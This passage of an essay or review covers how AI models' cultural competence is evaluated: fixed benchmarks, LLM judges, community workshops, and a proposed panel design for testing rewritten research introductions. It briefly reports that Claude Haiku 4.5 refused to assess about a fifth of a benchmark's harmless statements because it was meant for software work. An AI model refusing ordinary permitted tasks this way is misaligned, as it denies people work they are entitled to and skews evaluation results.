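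Using only papers from before ChatGPT would keep the models' habits out of the estimate of a community's norms, but the results would soon be out of date. The word "delve" illustrates both problems. CHI authors used it 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. Judging by the 2024 papers alone would overestimate how much HCI researchers like the word. Kosch and colleagues think it declined because newer models stopped producing it. Lepp and Smith's interviews suggest that some authors also avoid such words because they fear reviewers will object. If so, "delve" was rare in 2026 partly because of a new norm against it, whereas in 2022 few people had any use for it. The rates in those two years are almost the same, so researchers would have to ask authors and reviewers whether such a norm exists.

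## Why ask communities to help judge a model's cultural competence?

Researchers who test a model's cultural competence seldom consult the people it writes for. Most of their tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with stored answers or scoring instructions that they can run on any model. These benchmarks usually cover the manners and beliefs of nations, but the arguments about them apply equally to testing whether a model can write for education researchers.

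### Three sample items

NormAd, published in 2025, tests how well models judge everyday etiquette in 75 countries. In an invented example, a guest in Japan arrives for dinner without a gift, and the model has to say whether this is acceptable. A program then compares the model's answer with the stored one.

In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) object that most tests treat people as either belonging to a culture or not, although individuals follow some of its norms and reject others. Their test concerns health advice for 60 imaginary people from six cultures. The norms come from Mosaica, a reference work that experts compiled from interviews and contact with the communities. The researchers randomly assign cultural values to each person, and these values determine which norms the person follows or avoids. The model under test reads 18 earlier conversations with the person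 and then answers a health question from a real online forum.

One of the Afghan norms is fasting during Ramadan, which can affect when people take medicine. The imaginary people never state their background, so the model has to infer it from hints in the conversations. Another model, GPT-5.2, writes a checklist for each person and ticks the items that an answer satisfies. In an example from the scoring instructions, advice to take a medicine after the evening meal counts as respecting the fast, although it doesn't mention Ramadan.

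*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can identify whom a norm applies to. Of its 3,323 norms, 975 should apply to everyone, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 are each specific to one of 49 countries. For example, "One must not stick chopsticks upright into a bowl of rice" is culture-specific because the gesture recalls a funeral rite in China. The model has to label the norm as specific, pick its country from a list, and reject a statement that everyone must obey it. Some of the country norms come from a questionnaire that residents filled in and the rest from existing collections, but Liang and colleagues don't report how many came from each.

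### What a score can support

A model is aware of a norm if it can state the norm when asked. It is sensitive to the norm if it notices without being prompted that the norm matters in a particular case. It is competent if it then acts in a way that the people concerned would find appropriate. Asking a model whether NLP introductions usually list their contributions tests only awareness, and a fixed test can measure that well if its answer key is correct.

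CCBENCH's results illustrate the difference. The table gives the share of GPT-5.2's answers that suited the person, first for norms the person follows and then for those the person avoids.

| What GPT-5.2 saw | Norms followed | Norms avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Only the health question | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The question and earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The question and a list of the person's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

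Missing the hints explains only part of the failure, because GPT-5.2 still ignored most of the norms when it was given the list. The results for resisting stereotypes, in the last column, are much better, but a model given no information about the person scored almost as well. Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that models seem to resist stereotypes mainly because their ordinary advice contains nothing specific to these cultures. They could see this only because they also ran the test without any context, a baseline that the 2025 test on research introductions lacks.

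The scoring is shaky, though Varadarajan and colleagues call GPT-5.2 a robust stand-in for human judgement. On 50 answers, two human raters agreed with each other 74% of the time, and GPT-5.2 agreed with them 64% and 62% of the time. Suppose GPT-5.2 and a rater each approved 30% of the answers, close to the best overall score of any model given the conversations. They would agree 58% of the time by chance, so the average agreement of 63% would give a Cohen's kappa of only 0.12.

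GPT-5.2 also wrote the earlier conversations, helped select the health questions and was one of the five models tested. It came first on all four measures when the models were given the conversations. It may be the best of the five, or it may favour answers like its own. Some of the norms are also doubtful. One Afghan norm, that a person may eat "a diet high in carbohydrates and sugar", describes a habit that people may not expect of one another, and it is unclear how a doctor should respect it.

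Liang and colleagues report a gap between awareness and behaviour. Six of their 21 models labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly, but their responses to 40 to 42% of false statements about norms were scored as harmful. Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores was 0.09. However, the behaviour test asks the model whether a statement is accurate, so it is another test of knowledge. It doesn't include a user who needs advice or require the model to adapt anything.

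Some of the "false" statements may also be true. GPT-5.5 produced these by attributing a country's norms to a neighbouring country or presenting universal norms as coming from one place. Upright chopsticks are taboo in Japan as well as China, so a model that agreed with such a statement about Japan could be marked wrong for a correct answer. Models did badly on statements about neighbouring countries (41 to 71% harmful responses) and on universal norms tied to one place (44 to 87%). They did much better (2 to 17%) on statements that everyone must obey a local custom, which are plainly false. One would expect this pattern if many of the other statements were defensible. A few readers from the neighbouring countries could check them.

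A fixed test can support the claim that a model knows certain norms, or that it recognises certain hints more often than another model does. It can also reveal incompetence, since a model that ignores a stated need is unlikely to serve people well. A high score is weaker evidence of competence, because the people concerned have not seen the answers.

### Culture as something people do

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, argue that such tests rest on a mistaken idea of culture. They reviewed the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language models. Of these papers, 40% acknowledged covering only a few cultures, and 12% acknowledged that their data couldn't track cultural change. More than a third used nationality as a proxy for culture. Zhou and colleagues trace these problems to treating culture as a set of facts rather than something people make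 and contest through their interactions.

The linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton gives an example involving two Latina high school students from rival gangs. One asks the other in Spanish what she is looking at, and the other tells her not to speak Spanish because hers "ain't all that". The first student was using Spanish to assert that she was Mexican. The second rejected the claim, but by insulting her Spanish, she confirmed that good Spanish matters to being Mexican. A database entry saying that Mexican American students speak Spanish would not capture this dispute.

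The education reviewers who objected to the word "minorities" were also enforcing a norm. Zhou and colleagues recommend collecting exchanges in which people suggest, enforce or dispute norms. For research writing, these would include peer reviews and authors' replies.

Zhou and colleagues also suggest localisation, a more modest goal than general cultural competence. Developers would state what an application is for and who will use it, then test it for that use. For a health chatbot, users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality. Rewriting an introduction for NLP readers is a similarly narrow task, so their criticism applies less to it than to a test covering 75 countries.

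### Choices that look neutral

Anthropologists have studied culture for over a century, mostly by living among people and taking part in their lives. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) draw on that work to criticise 20 benchmarks, checking them for six faults: relying on websites with mostly Western, urban users; treating countries as cultures; letting a few annotators stand for a whole group; reducing moral questions to survey ratings; taking the majority view as the truth; and taking situations out of context.

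AlKhamissi and colleagues' table lists four of these faults for NormAd, but not treating countries as cultures, even though NormAd sorts etiquette by country. In their text, they also criticize BBQ, a test of stereotypes, for lacking context, but they don't mark that fault in the table. Because they chose the benchmarks by hand and the table has 21 entries instead of 20, it is better used as a list of things to check than as a measure of how common the faults are. They want social scientists to help lead benchmark projects from the start and annotators to record their reasons and disagreements.

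Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), including Bhatt, extend the criticism in *Culture is Everywhere* to tests that nobody labels as cultural. They cite a finding that 28% of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. They also note that a Korean email to a superior often begins with a remark about the season or the weather, which a test of email writing based on English habits would not reward. Asking people to rate the output doesn't avoid the problem. In one study they cite, Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores, so two groups could like a text equally but rate it differently.

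Oh and colleagues say that "well-structured" writing is another standard that only looks universal. They write that Western readers often prefer concise, linear prose more strongly than readers in some East Asian countries do. One of their two sources is Robert Kaplan's 1966 comparison of paragraphs, so they rely on the kind of national contrast that Holliday warned would produce stereotypes. Their general point doesn't depend on that contrast, since the academics Russell interviewed also meant different things by "clear".

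The test on introductions involves many such choices, including using a community's averages as the target and leaving out norms that are hard to measure. Each is defensible, but readers in the target communities didn't make any of them.

### What people notice that a score does not

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, asked people to judge images of their own cultures. Local partners recruited 11 participants in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Each participant wrote requests for an image generator, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented on the results alone. The participants then discussed the images in workshops of about four hours. The researchers left participants to define what made a representation good.

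From the discussions they drew five criteria. The last column of the table extends these to research introductions, which the workshops didn't cover.

| Criterion | Fault in an image | Similar fault in an introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The Lotus Tower in Sri Lanka has the wrong shape | A finding has changed |
| Missingness | Sri Lanka is an island, but no image has a beach | An NLP introduction doesn't list its contributions |
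| Specificity | Pakistani women wear clothes that look Arab | The text would suit any field in computing |
| Coherence | Women at a place known for protests look dressed for a picnic | A story about one letter leads straight into accuracy scores |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard | The word "minorities" annoys education reviewers |

Standard scores for images mostly measure incorrectness, which can often be judged definitively. The metrics for introductions don't measure even that, and a word count would hardly reflect the connotation of a single word. Qadri and colleagues show that people use criteria the standard image scores leave out. But they didn't run those scores on the same images, so their study doesn't show how often a score would differ from a participant's judgment.

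Participants could often see a fault without being able to explain it. They said "there's a vibe" or "there's an energy". Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, and it limits what communities can contribute by writing down rules. It therefore makes sense to have community members judge finished texts as well as propose criteria.

Participants also disagreed about how images should represent their culture. When images of Pakistani women showed only traditional clothes, one participant argued that the culture should come before "a small minority of women", while another wanted at least one woman in four to look modern. Some wanted clean streets, to counter the idea that Pakistan is backward, while others wanted the stray cats and electricity poles. An Indian participant from Kashmir said that including more Muslim women might count as diversity elsewhere but would only reflect the majority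 there.

Discussion filled some gaps in participants' knowledge. Participants in Pakistan learned that people in Skardu celebrate Nauroz with ten days of festivities and egg contests. One participant had never heard of the holiday in Lahore or Karachi. But discussion might also push people towards the most confident speaker's view. Qadri and colleagues collected individual judgements first, which would help to detect such shifts, but they don't report how many people changed their minds.

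### Cost, disagreement and bad norms

Fixed tests have practical advantages. Liang and colleagues gave 21 models the same 5,671 statements, and anyone can give those statements to a newer model. When they had models from two other companies rescore a sample of the answers, the ranking hardly changed. The workshops took 37 people four hours each, or about 148 hours in total. Running a separate round for each of 21 models would take over 3,100 hours. A different group might also judge more leniently. Qadri and colleagues accept that their method doesn't scale well, and Oh and colleagues agree that benchmarks are useful for comparing models' general abilities.

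Still, repeating a test doesn't correct a wrong answer key, and someone has to read what the models wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess about a fifth of the statements, often on the grounds that it was meant for software work. These refusals gave it the lowest rate of harmful responses, so Liang and colleagues had to leave it out of that comparison. A reasonable compromise is for community members to choose what to test, check the answer key and judge a sample of outputs, while a program does the rest.

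Disagreement within a community is a poor reason to prefer fixed tests, because the people who make those tests face it too, and they usually settle it before anyone sees a score. Liang and colleagues discarded 1,022 of 4,345 candidate norms because fewer than two of three annotators confirmed the proposed label. Many of the discarded norms they inspected concerned hospitality, respect for family, or religious rules about food. They consider the exclusion a strength because the remaining labels are clearer, but a model that gives advice will also have to handle unclear cases. If 12 of 20 education researchers would accept a rewritten introduction, reporting those numbers is more informative than calling the text acceptable.

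The risk of entrenching bad norms is harder to deal with. Some reviewers interviewed by Lepp and Smith used to take grammatical errors as a sign of weaker science. A panel of such reviewers would reward a model for satisfying their prejudice. In CCBENCH, one Chinese norm is that a person may stop taking prescribed medicine once symptoms subside, and one Nepali norm is to put off seeing a doctor until symptoms are severe. Advice that simply followed these norms could be dangerous.

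Oh and colleagues explicitly say that they don't want all cultural norms accepted uncritically. Liang and colleagues treat universal norms as holding regardless of local opinion, and draw many of them from human rights treaties and medical ethics. But 156 of their 975 universal norms come from Social Chemistry 101, which AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise for inheriting the biases of Reddit's users. Standards from outside a community therefore need scrutiny too.

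The limits of a community's judgment are easier to set for research writing. Its members can judge whether an introduction fits their expectations, but their approval shouldn't excuse a false finding or an invented letter.

### Do interviews collect stereotypes?

Asking communities carries its own risk, because they may report beliefs about a culture that don't show how its members behave. This risk follows from another argument by Zhou and colleagues. Someone from the American Midwest who calls a fizzy drink "pop" reveals something about where they come from. The belief that Midwesterners say "pop" is a separate piece of cultural knowledge, which people can hold without ever having met a Midwesterner. Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers who compile norms from online discussions of culture collect only beliefs like this one. They call such beliefs stereotypes, following the linguist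 William Labov, who used the word for features of language that people comment on.

A stereotype in this sense may be true, but it can also persist after the practice behind it has ended. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers by traits once associated with the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities. A collection of such beliefs also leaves out whatever people never discuss.

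Both problems could affect interviews about writing. One interviewee said "In NLP we care about numbers" and doubted that education researchers do, and both views are beliefs about a culture. Hedging is not among the 12 norms from the interviews, perhaps because authors rarely think about it. The questionnaire behind ScopeBench probably makes this problem worse, since it asks residents for behaviours that outsiders may not know, and people will tend to answer with customs they have already heard foreigners remark on.

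When an interview is based on a real text, the interviewer can ask about choices the writer would never have mentioned, as Odell and colleagues did with greetings and signatures. The interviewer can also check the writer's claims against the text. For example, an author's claim that education readers dislike numbers is less plausible if the education version contains as many as the NLP version.

But the text may itself follow a stereotype. An author who believes that education researchers dislike numbers will probably delete some before submitting to them, even if no education researcher would have minded. Comparing the two versions then shows that the belief affects how people write, but not that the readers hold the norm. Bhatt and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking authors about the reviews they had received.

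None of the interview studies tests how much of this problem remains. Showing specialists both versions of a paper would help, but the versions differ in many ways, so undoing one change at a time would be more informative. Researchers could put the deleted numbers back into the education version and ask people who have worked only in education which text they prefer, without saying which one the author submitted. If those readers had no preference, or preferred the text with the numbers, the reported norm would be a stereotype that authors had been following.

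## How have community-built evaluations worked, and how much say did participants have?

Two 2026 projects let the people concerned help build tests of AI models. One tests health advice in Indian languages, and the other tests images of cultural objects. In both projects, researchers had to turn what people told them into criteria and scores, as Bhatt and colleagues did with their interviews.

### Health questions from Indian users

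*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a test of how well language models answer health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Microsoft Research India ran it with Karya, which offers paid digital work to people with few opportunities, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to help set standards for AI.

The researchers began by interviewing five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. They had planned to collect sample questions with scoring rules, but soon let the organisations talk freely. One said that if a woman's family opposes her taking a training course, a chatbot shouldn't just tell her that taking it is her "individual freedom". Others wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before answering. One organisation would accept a slightly misleading reassurance,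 such as "if you take medication you will be alright", but another wanted complete and accurate answers with references.

Karya then recruited 15 data workers, who wrote 810 questions at ten rupees per question. One worker asked whether it is true that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Someone compiling questions from medical exams would be unlikely to think of the second question. But the researchers' examples influenced the workers. After seeing a sample question about snakebites, several wrote about rat bites.

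The researchers condensed the organisations' advice into four criteria: whether an answer is clear, helpful, accurate, and complete without being wordy. These criteria would suit almost any chatbot. Sensitivity to the family is no longer a separate criterion. Neither is asking for missing details, partly because the test allowed only one reply.

Qwen3 from China, Llama 3.1 405B from the United States, and Sarvam-M from India answered the questions. Karya paid 23 people to evaluate the answers, at 20 rupees per evaluation. Twelve of them had also written questions. The evaluators rated answers "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each criterion, chose the better of two answers, and recorded spoken explanations. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M itself also judged the answers.

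People and LLM judges broadly agreed on the average scores, with Qwen3 first, Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. Agreement on only three models isn't strong evidence that the LLM judges work. In the direct comparisons, people preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o's judgments favored Sarvam-M.

The LLM judges gave most answers nearly full marks. Hamna and colleagues measured the spread of the scores as the standard deviation divided by the average, which was about 0.06 for the LLM judges and 0.27 for people. If both had averaged 7 points out of 8, the judges' scores would typically have varied by about 0.4 points and people's by 1.9. The two LLM judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's.

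Hamna and colleagues take the wider spread to mean that people notice more, and the raters did penalise missing information and small errors that the judges overlooked. But some of the spread may come from some raters being stricter than others, which would also lower the correlation. The raters found accuracy hard to judge, so their scores are better evidence of whether an answer is clear and useful than of whether it is medically correct.

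The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes a later, larger version of Samiksha, with more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and over 100,000 human evaluations. Experts and civil-society organisations check a sample of this version's ratings, which should improve their accuracy.

### What makes a picture of a cane right

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) followed Wallach and colleagues' advice to define a concept explicitly before building an instrument. They involved 27 people in writing the definition: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala.

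Members of the research team who belonged to these communities chose two objects for each community. The blind participants discussed a guide cane and a braille notetaker, which is an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The Tamil Nadu group discussed the Pallanguzhi board game and the Mridangam drum. The Kerala group discussed the Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam racing boat. In one-hour online workshops, participants considered generated images and real photographs, with descriptions available to blind participants. They said whether each picture could represent the object to the public, then listed the features that mattered most.

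The researchers turned these comments into rubrics of about five to ten yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to satisfy all of them. A guide cane, for example, needs white sections and a tip at the bottom, and must not look like a wooden walking stick. Participants in all three communities cared about whether the object would work and whether people could tell it from similar things. One participant from Kerala said, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

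For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the saree was much like the community's. Its rubric for the drum left out the black circle on the drumhead, which is needed for the drum's tone, and its rubric for the notetaker required a visual display, which is no use to a blind person. Some differences concerned preferences rather than facts. Notetakers commonly have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille kind, partly because they were campaigning for more public money for accessible technology. Even complete information about notetakers would not give a model a basis for making that choice for them.

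The finished rubrics matched the majority's verdict on more than 80% of the workshop images. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak test, because they built the rubrics from comments on the same images. Participants disagreed about a third of the images, so no single rubric could have satisfied everyone.

### Where automated judges fail

The researchers then generated 50 new images of each object. A team member and GPT-4o each applied the rubric to them. The last column of the table shows how often a program that rejected every image would have agreed with the team member.

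| Object | Researcher approved | GPT-4o approved | Agreement | Agreement if rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than this crude program only on the guide cane. The researcher had approved only about a quarter of the notetaker images that GPT-4o approved, and none of the boat images.

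GPT-4o was good at judging obvious features, agreeing with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white. It did badly on shape, layout and material, with 39% agreement on whether braille cells were valid, 43% on the shape of the boat's stern and 46% on the material of the drumhead. Some of these are hard for people to see in a picture too. Errors also accumulate when an image must satisfy every criterion. If a judge applies each of eight criteria correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will approve a faultless image only 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

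Newer judges have similar trouble with text. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh helped mark cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 responses from language models. One story used the smell of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although Indonesians associate the smell with funerals. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the errors with an F1 of 0.51, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.50. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked. The test is somewhat harsh because it counts only errors that every human checker accepted, so a judge loses marks for flagging a debatable one. Judges did better when given examples, along with definitions of the error types adapted from the criteria of Qadri and colleagues.

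An LLM judge can also be accurate for one community but not another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people from five African communities to score illustrated stories about living with diabetes. Scores from five recent LLM judges correlated strongly with those of Luo participants (0.82 to 0.89). For AmaXhosa stories, no correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For Xichangana stories, the judges scored 35 to 45 points too high on a 100-point scale. Averaging over all five communities would have hidden these differences.

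LLM judges are more reliable when the right answer is clear. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) finds that LLM judges agree with people on whether a riddle's answer is correct about as well as people agree with each other. In *The Culture Within* (2026), LLM judges agreed with people about 86% of the time on whether a response fitted a documented norm. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares criteria using the same judges and the same people. Agreement between judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people on task quality, but only 58% and 66% as high on two subjective criteria.

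An LLM judge can probably detect whether an introduction lists its contributions. It is less likely to flag a word like "minorities" that will annoy education reviewers. Academics mean different things by "clear", but a judge given that criterion has to apply one meaning, as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out. Agreement with "humans" is also ambiguous. *Jury Duty* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a judge with several groups of people, because it may match one group's views and not another's.

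### Being consulted and deciding

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four degrees of participation. The last column applies them to a test of academic writing.

| Degree | What participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Give their views | Education researchers tell an interviewer what they expect of an introduction |
| Include | Discuss options that others drew up | They debate a draft list of norms |
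| Collaborate | Help create the options | They write criteria together with the researchers |
| Own | Shape the process and decide the outcome | They choose what to test and have the final vote |

A project can give participants more say in some decisions than in others, so Delgado and colleagues recommend asking why people are taking part, what they can change, who they are and how they contribute. They don't insist that every project hand control to participants.

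A review of 80 papers on AI projects that described their methods as participatory found that most of the projects only consulted people. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of them. Only eight let participants shape the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out using AI. Fewer than a quarter involved the same people more than once. One person interviewed for the review admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing.

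Delgado and colleagues disagree that some participation is always better than none. Participation can exploit people whose work benefits only the researchers, or it can be just for show. It may also let people choose only among fixed options, which critics call "pseudo-participation", and so replace better forms of participation.

The next table shows who made the main decisions in the two 2026 projects and in *Research Borderlands*.

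| Decision | Samiksha | Image rubrics | *Research Borderlands* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | Researchers, with topics from the organisations | Researchers from the communities | Researchers, after a survey |
| Who proposed criteria | Organisations | Participants | Interviewees |
| Who settled the criteria | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Who supplied the test material | Data workers | Researchers | Researchers |
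| Who scored the models' outputs | Data workers and LLM judges | A researcher and GPT-4o | Computer programs |

Samiksha's data workers come closest to collaborating, because they wrote the questions. The project consulted civil-society organisations but gave them no vote on the final criteria. Hamna and colleagues call the pipeline "co-created", which fits the questions better than the criteria. They plan to pay the organisations in future rounds and have them review the topics and rubrics.

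Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation. Participants proposed criteria instead of choosing from a list, but the researchers decided which ones to keep. They dropped criteria that participants disagreed about, such as one on whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape, and concede that this can favour dominant views. The team included researchers from the same communities, which surely helped it understand the comments, but participants still had no vote on which criteria were kept.

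### Human-centred and participatory research

A human-centred study starts from what people need and do, while a participatory one also lets them share in the decisions. Bhatt and colleagues accurately call their study "human-centered", because researchers' own answers determined which part of a paper it covers, how it groups papers and which norms it lists.

This is consultation on Delgado and colleagues' scale of participation. The three researchers agreed on the list of norms among themselves and chose the metrics. The paper doesn't describe interviewees approving the list, choosing metrics or scoring the models' rewrites. Its conclusion still calls the work a "case-study in adapting participatory approaches", which is fair if it means a first step. The researchers also repeat the warning against superficial participation.

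If the interviewees had had more say in the study, they might have asked for a test of a model's feedback instead of its rewriting, since most of them liked the idea of a model that comments on drafts. They would probably also have objected to the formality metric, which matched neither of the meanings they gave to "formality".

### A fuller design for academic writing

A team testing whether a model can adapt computing papers for education journals could invite a panel of 24 education researchers, drawn at random from the journals' recent authors and from doctoral programmes rather than from its own contacts. Eighteen should have published only in education, or not yet published at all. The other six should have published in both fields, because they can explain how the fields differ. At least ten of the 24 should be doctoral students or postdocs, and at least eight should write in a second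 language.

The panel meets before any test exists and decides whether rewriting is worth testing. It may prefer a test of feedback, or want no such tool. If it chooses rewriting, each member is interviewed individually about real introductions and accepts or refuses alternatives, as in the discourse-based interview. The researchers draft criteria from the answers, and the panel edits and votes on them. The panel has the final say on what suits education readers, but it can't vote to accept a rewrite that changes a finding.

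Ochieng and colleagues offer a good model for handling disagreement. Their participants first scored stories alone, then discussed them in three two-hour sessions, starting with the stories they agreed on, then those they disagreed on, and finally the whole set. Participants could keep or revise their views. The writing panel could do the same and record its votes and reasons before and after discussion.

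Suppose 14 members want the main result in the first paragraph and ten don't, and after discussion the vote is 15 to nine. The team would publish both counts. If most of the nine do classroom observation and most of the 15 analyse test scores, the team should score introductions separately for the two groups instead of dropping the criterion. The votes should be secret, since a student may disagree with a professor who could later review the student's papers. If second-language writers object that a criterion penalises harmless wording, the team can report the results with and without it.

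For the scoring, 20 authors who have adapted a computing paper for education supply both versions of the introduction. Finding them may be the hardest part, because only one mention of education came up in the survey by Bhatt and colleagues. The model adds two more versions, one from a plain request to rewrite the text and one from a request to adapt it for education. This gives four versions of each introduction:

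- the computing original
- the author's education version
- the model's plain rewrite
- the model's education version

All versions have the same layout and no names. Each panel member reads one version of each of the 20 introductions, so every version gets six readers. They say whether they would accept it in an education journal, score it on the criteria and give a brief reason. They shouldn't know who or what wrote it, just as the annotators in *The Culture Within* didn't know which model had produced a response or how the LLM judges had scored it. Afterwards, panel members guess whether a model wrote each text. If they usually guess right, the scores may partly reflect a dislike of AI. The authors separately check whether the model changed their findings.

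An LLM judge can score the same texts. The team should keep using it only for criteria on which its scores match panel members' scores about as closely as the members' scores match one another.

Bhatt and colleagues paid each interviewee $40 for taking part, including a one-hour interview. At $40 an hour, the design would cost about $17,000 in payments:

| Task | People | Hours each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
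| Deciding what to test | 24 | 1 | $960 |
| Individual interviews | 24 | 1 | $960 |
| Agreeing on criteria | 24 | 6 | $5,760 |
| Practice and blind scoring | 24 | 6 | $5,760 |
| Discussing the results | 24 | 2 | $1,920 |
| Supplying and checking texts | 20 | 2 | $1,600 |

The researchers' salaries would probably cost more than that. Payments for eleven communities would total about $187,000. Testing another model's education versions would be cheaper, at $1,200 for 30 hours of rating (120 ratings of 15 minutes each), plus the authors' time for checking. A team with less money should keep the blind scoring by people who have worked only in education, because *Research Borderlands* has nothing like it.

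The results would still be rough because, with 120 ratings per version, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points in reader acceptance between two versions could easily be due to chance. The design also gives participants less than full ownership, because the researchers chose education and set the budget.

### Who is left out

Delgado and colleagues warn about using stand-ins, such as teachers who play children in a design exercise. The interviewees in *Research Borderlands* were also stand-ins, though to a lesser degree, since the interviewee who described what education researchers want also works in NLP.

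All ten interviewees were experienced researchers, so the study also missed people who were still learning the norms. Students know which norms nobody explained to them and which ones a reviewer criticized them for breaking, details a professor may have forgotten about their own training. However, Kruse's survey showed that students aren't always reliable guides to what a field expects.

Panels can unintentionally exclude second-language writers, who know how people are harmed when they are judged by norms of fluency. Johnson and colleagues held all their workshops in English, including those for people from Tamil Nadu and Kerala, so anyone uncomfortable in English could hardly take part. A writing panel could send out its questions in advance, accept written comments and let members discuss in another language they share.

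Some people will be missing from any panel of volunteers. Samiksha's 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36, all but one had studied at university, and all already used chatbots. They wrote questions about caring for elderly relatives, but the relatives might have asked different ones. Similarly, researchers who refuse to use AI may not volunteer to test it, and people who gave up research after several rejections won't appear in a list of recent authors. The team could look for them through professional associations and former doctoral students. It should also publish who took part so readers can see whose expectations the scores represent.
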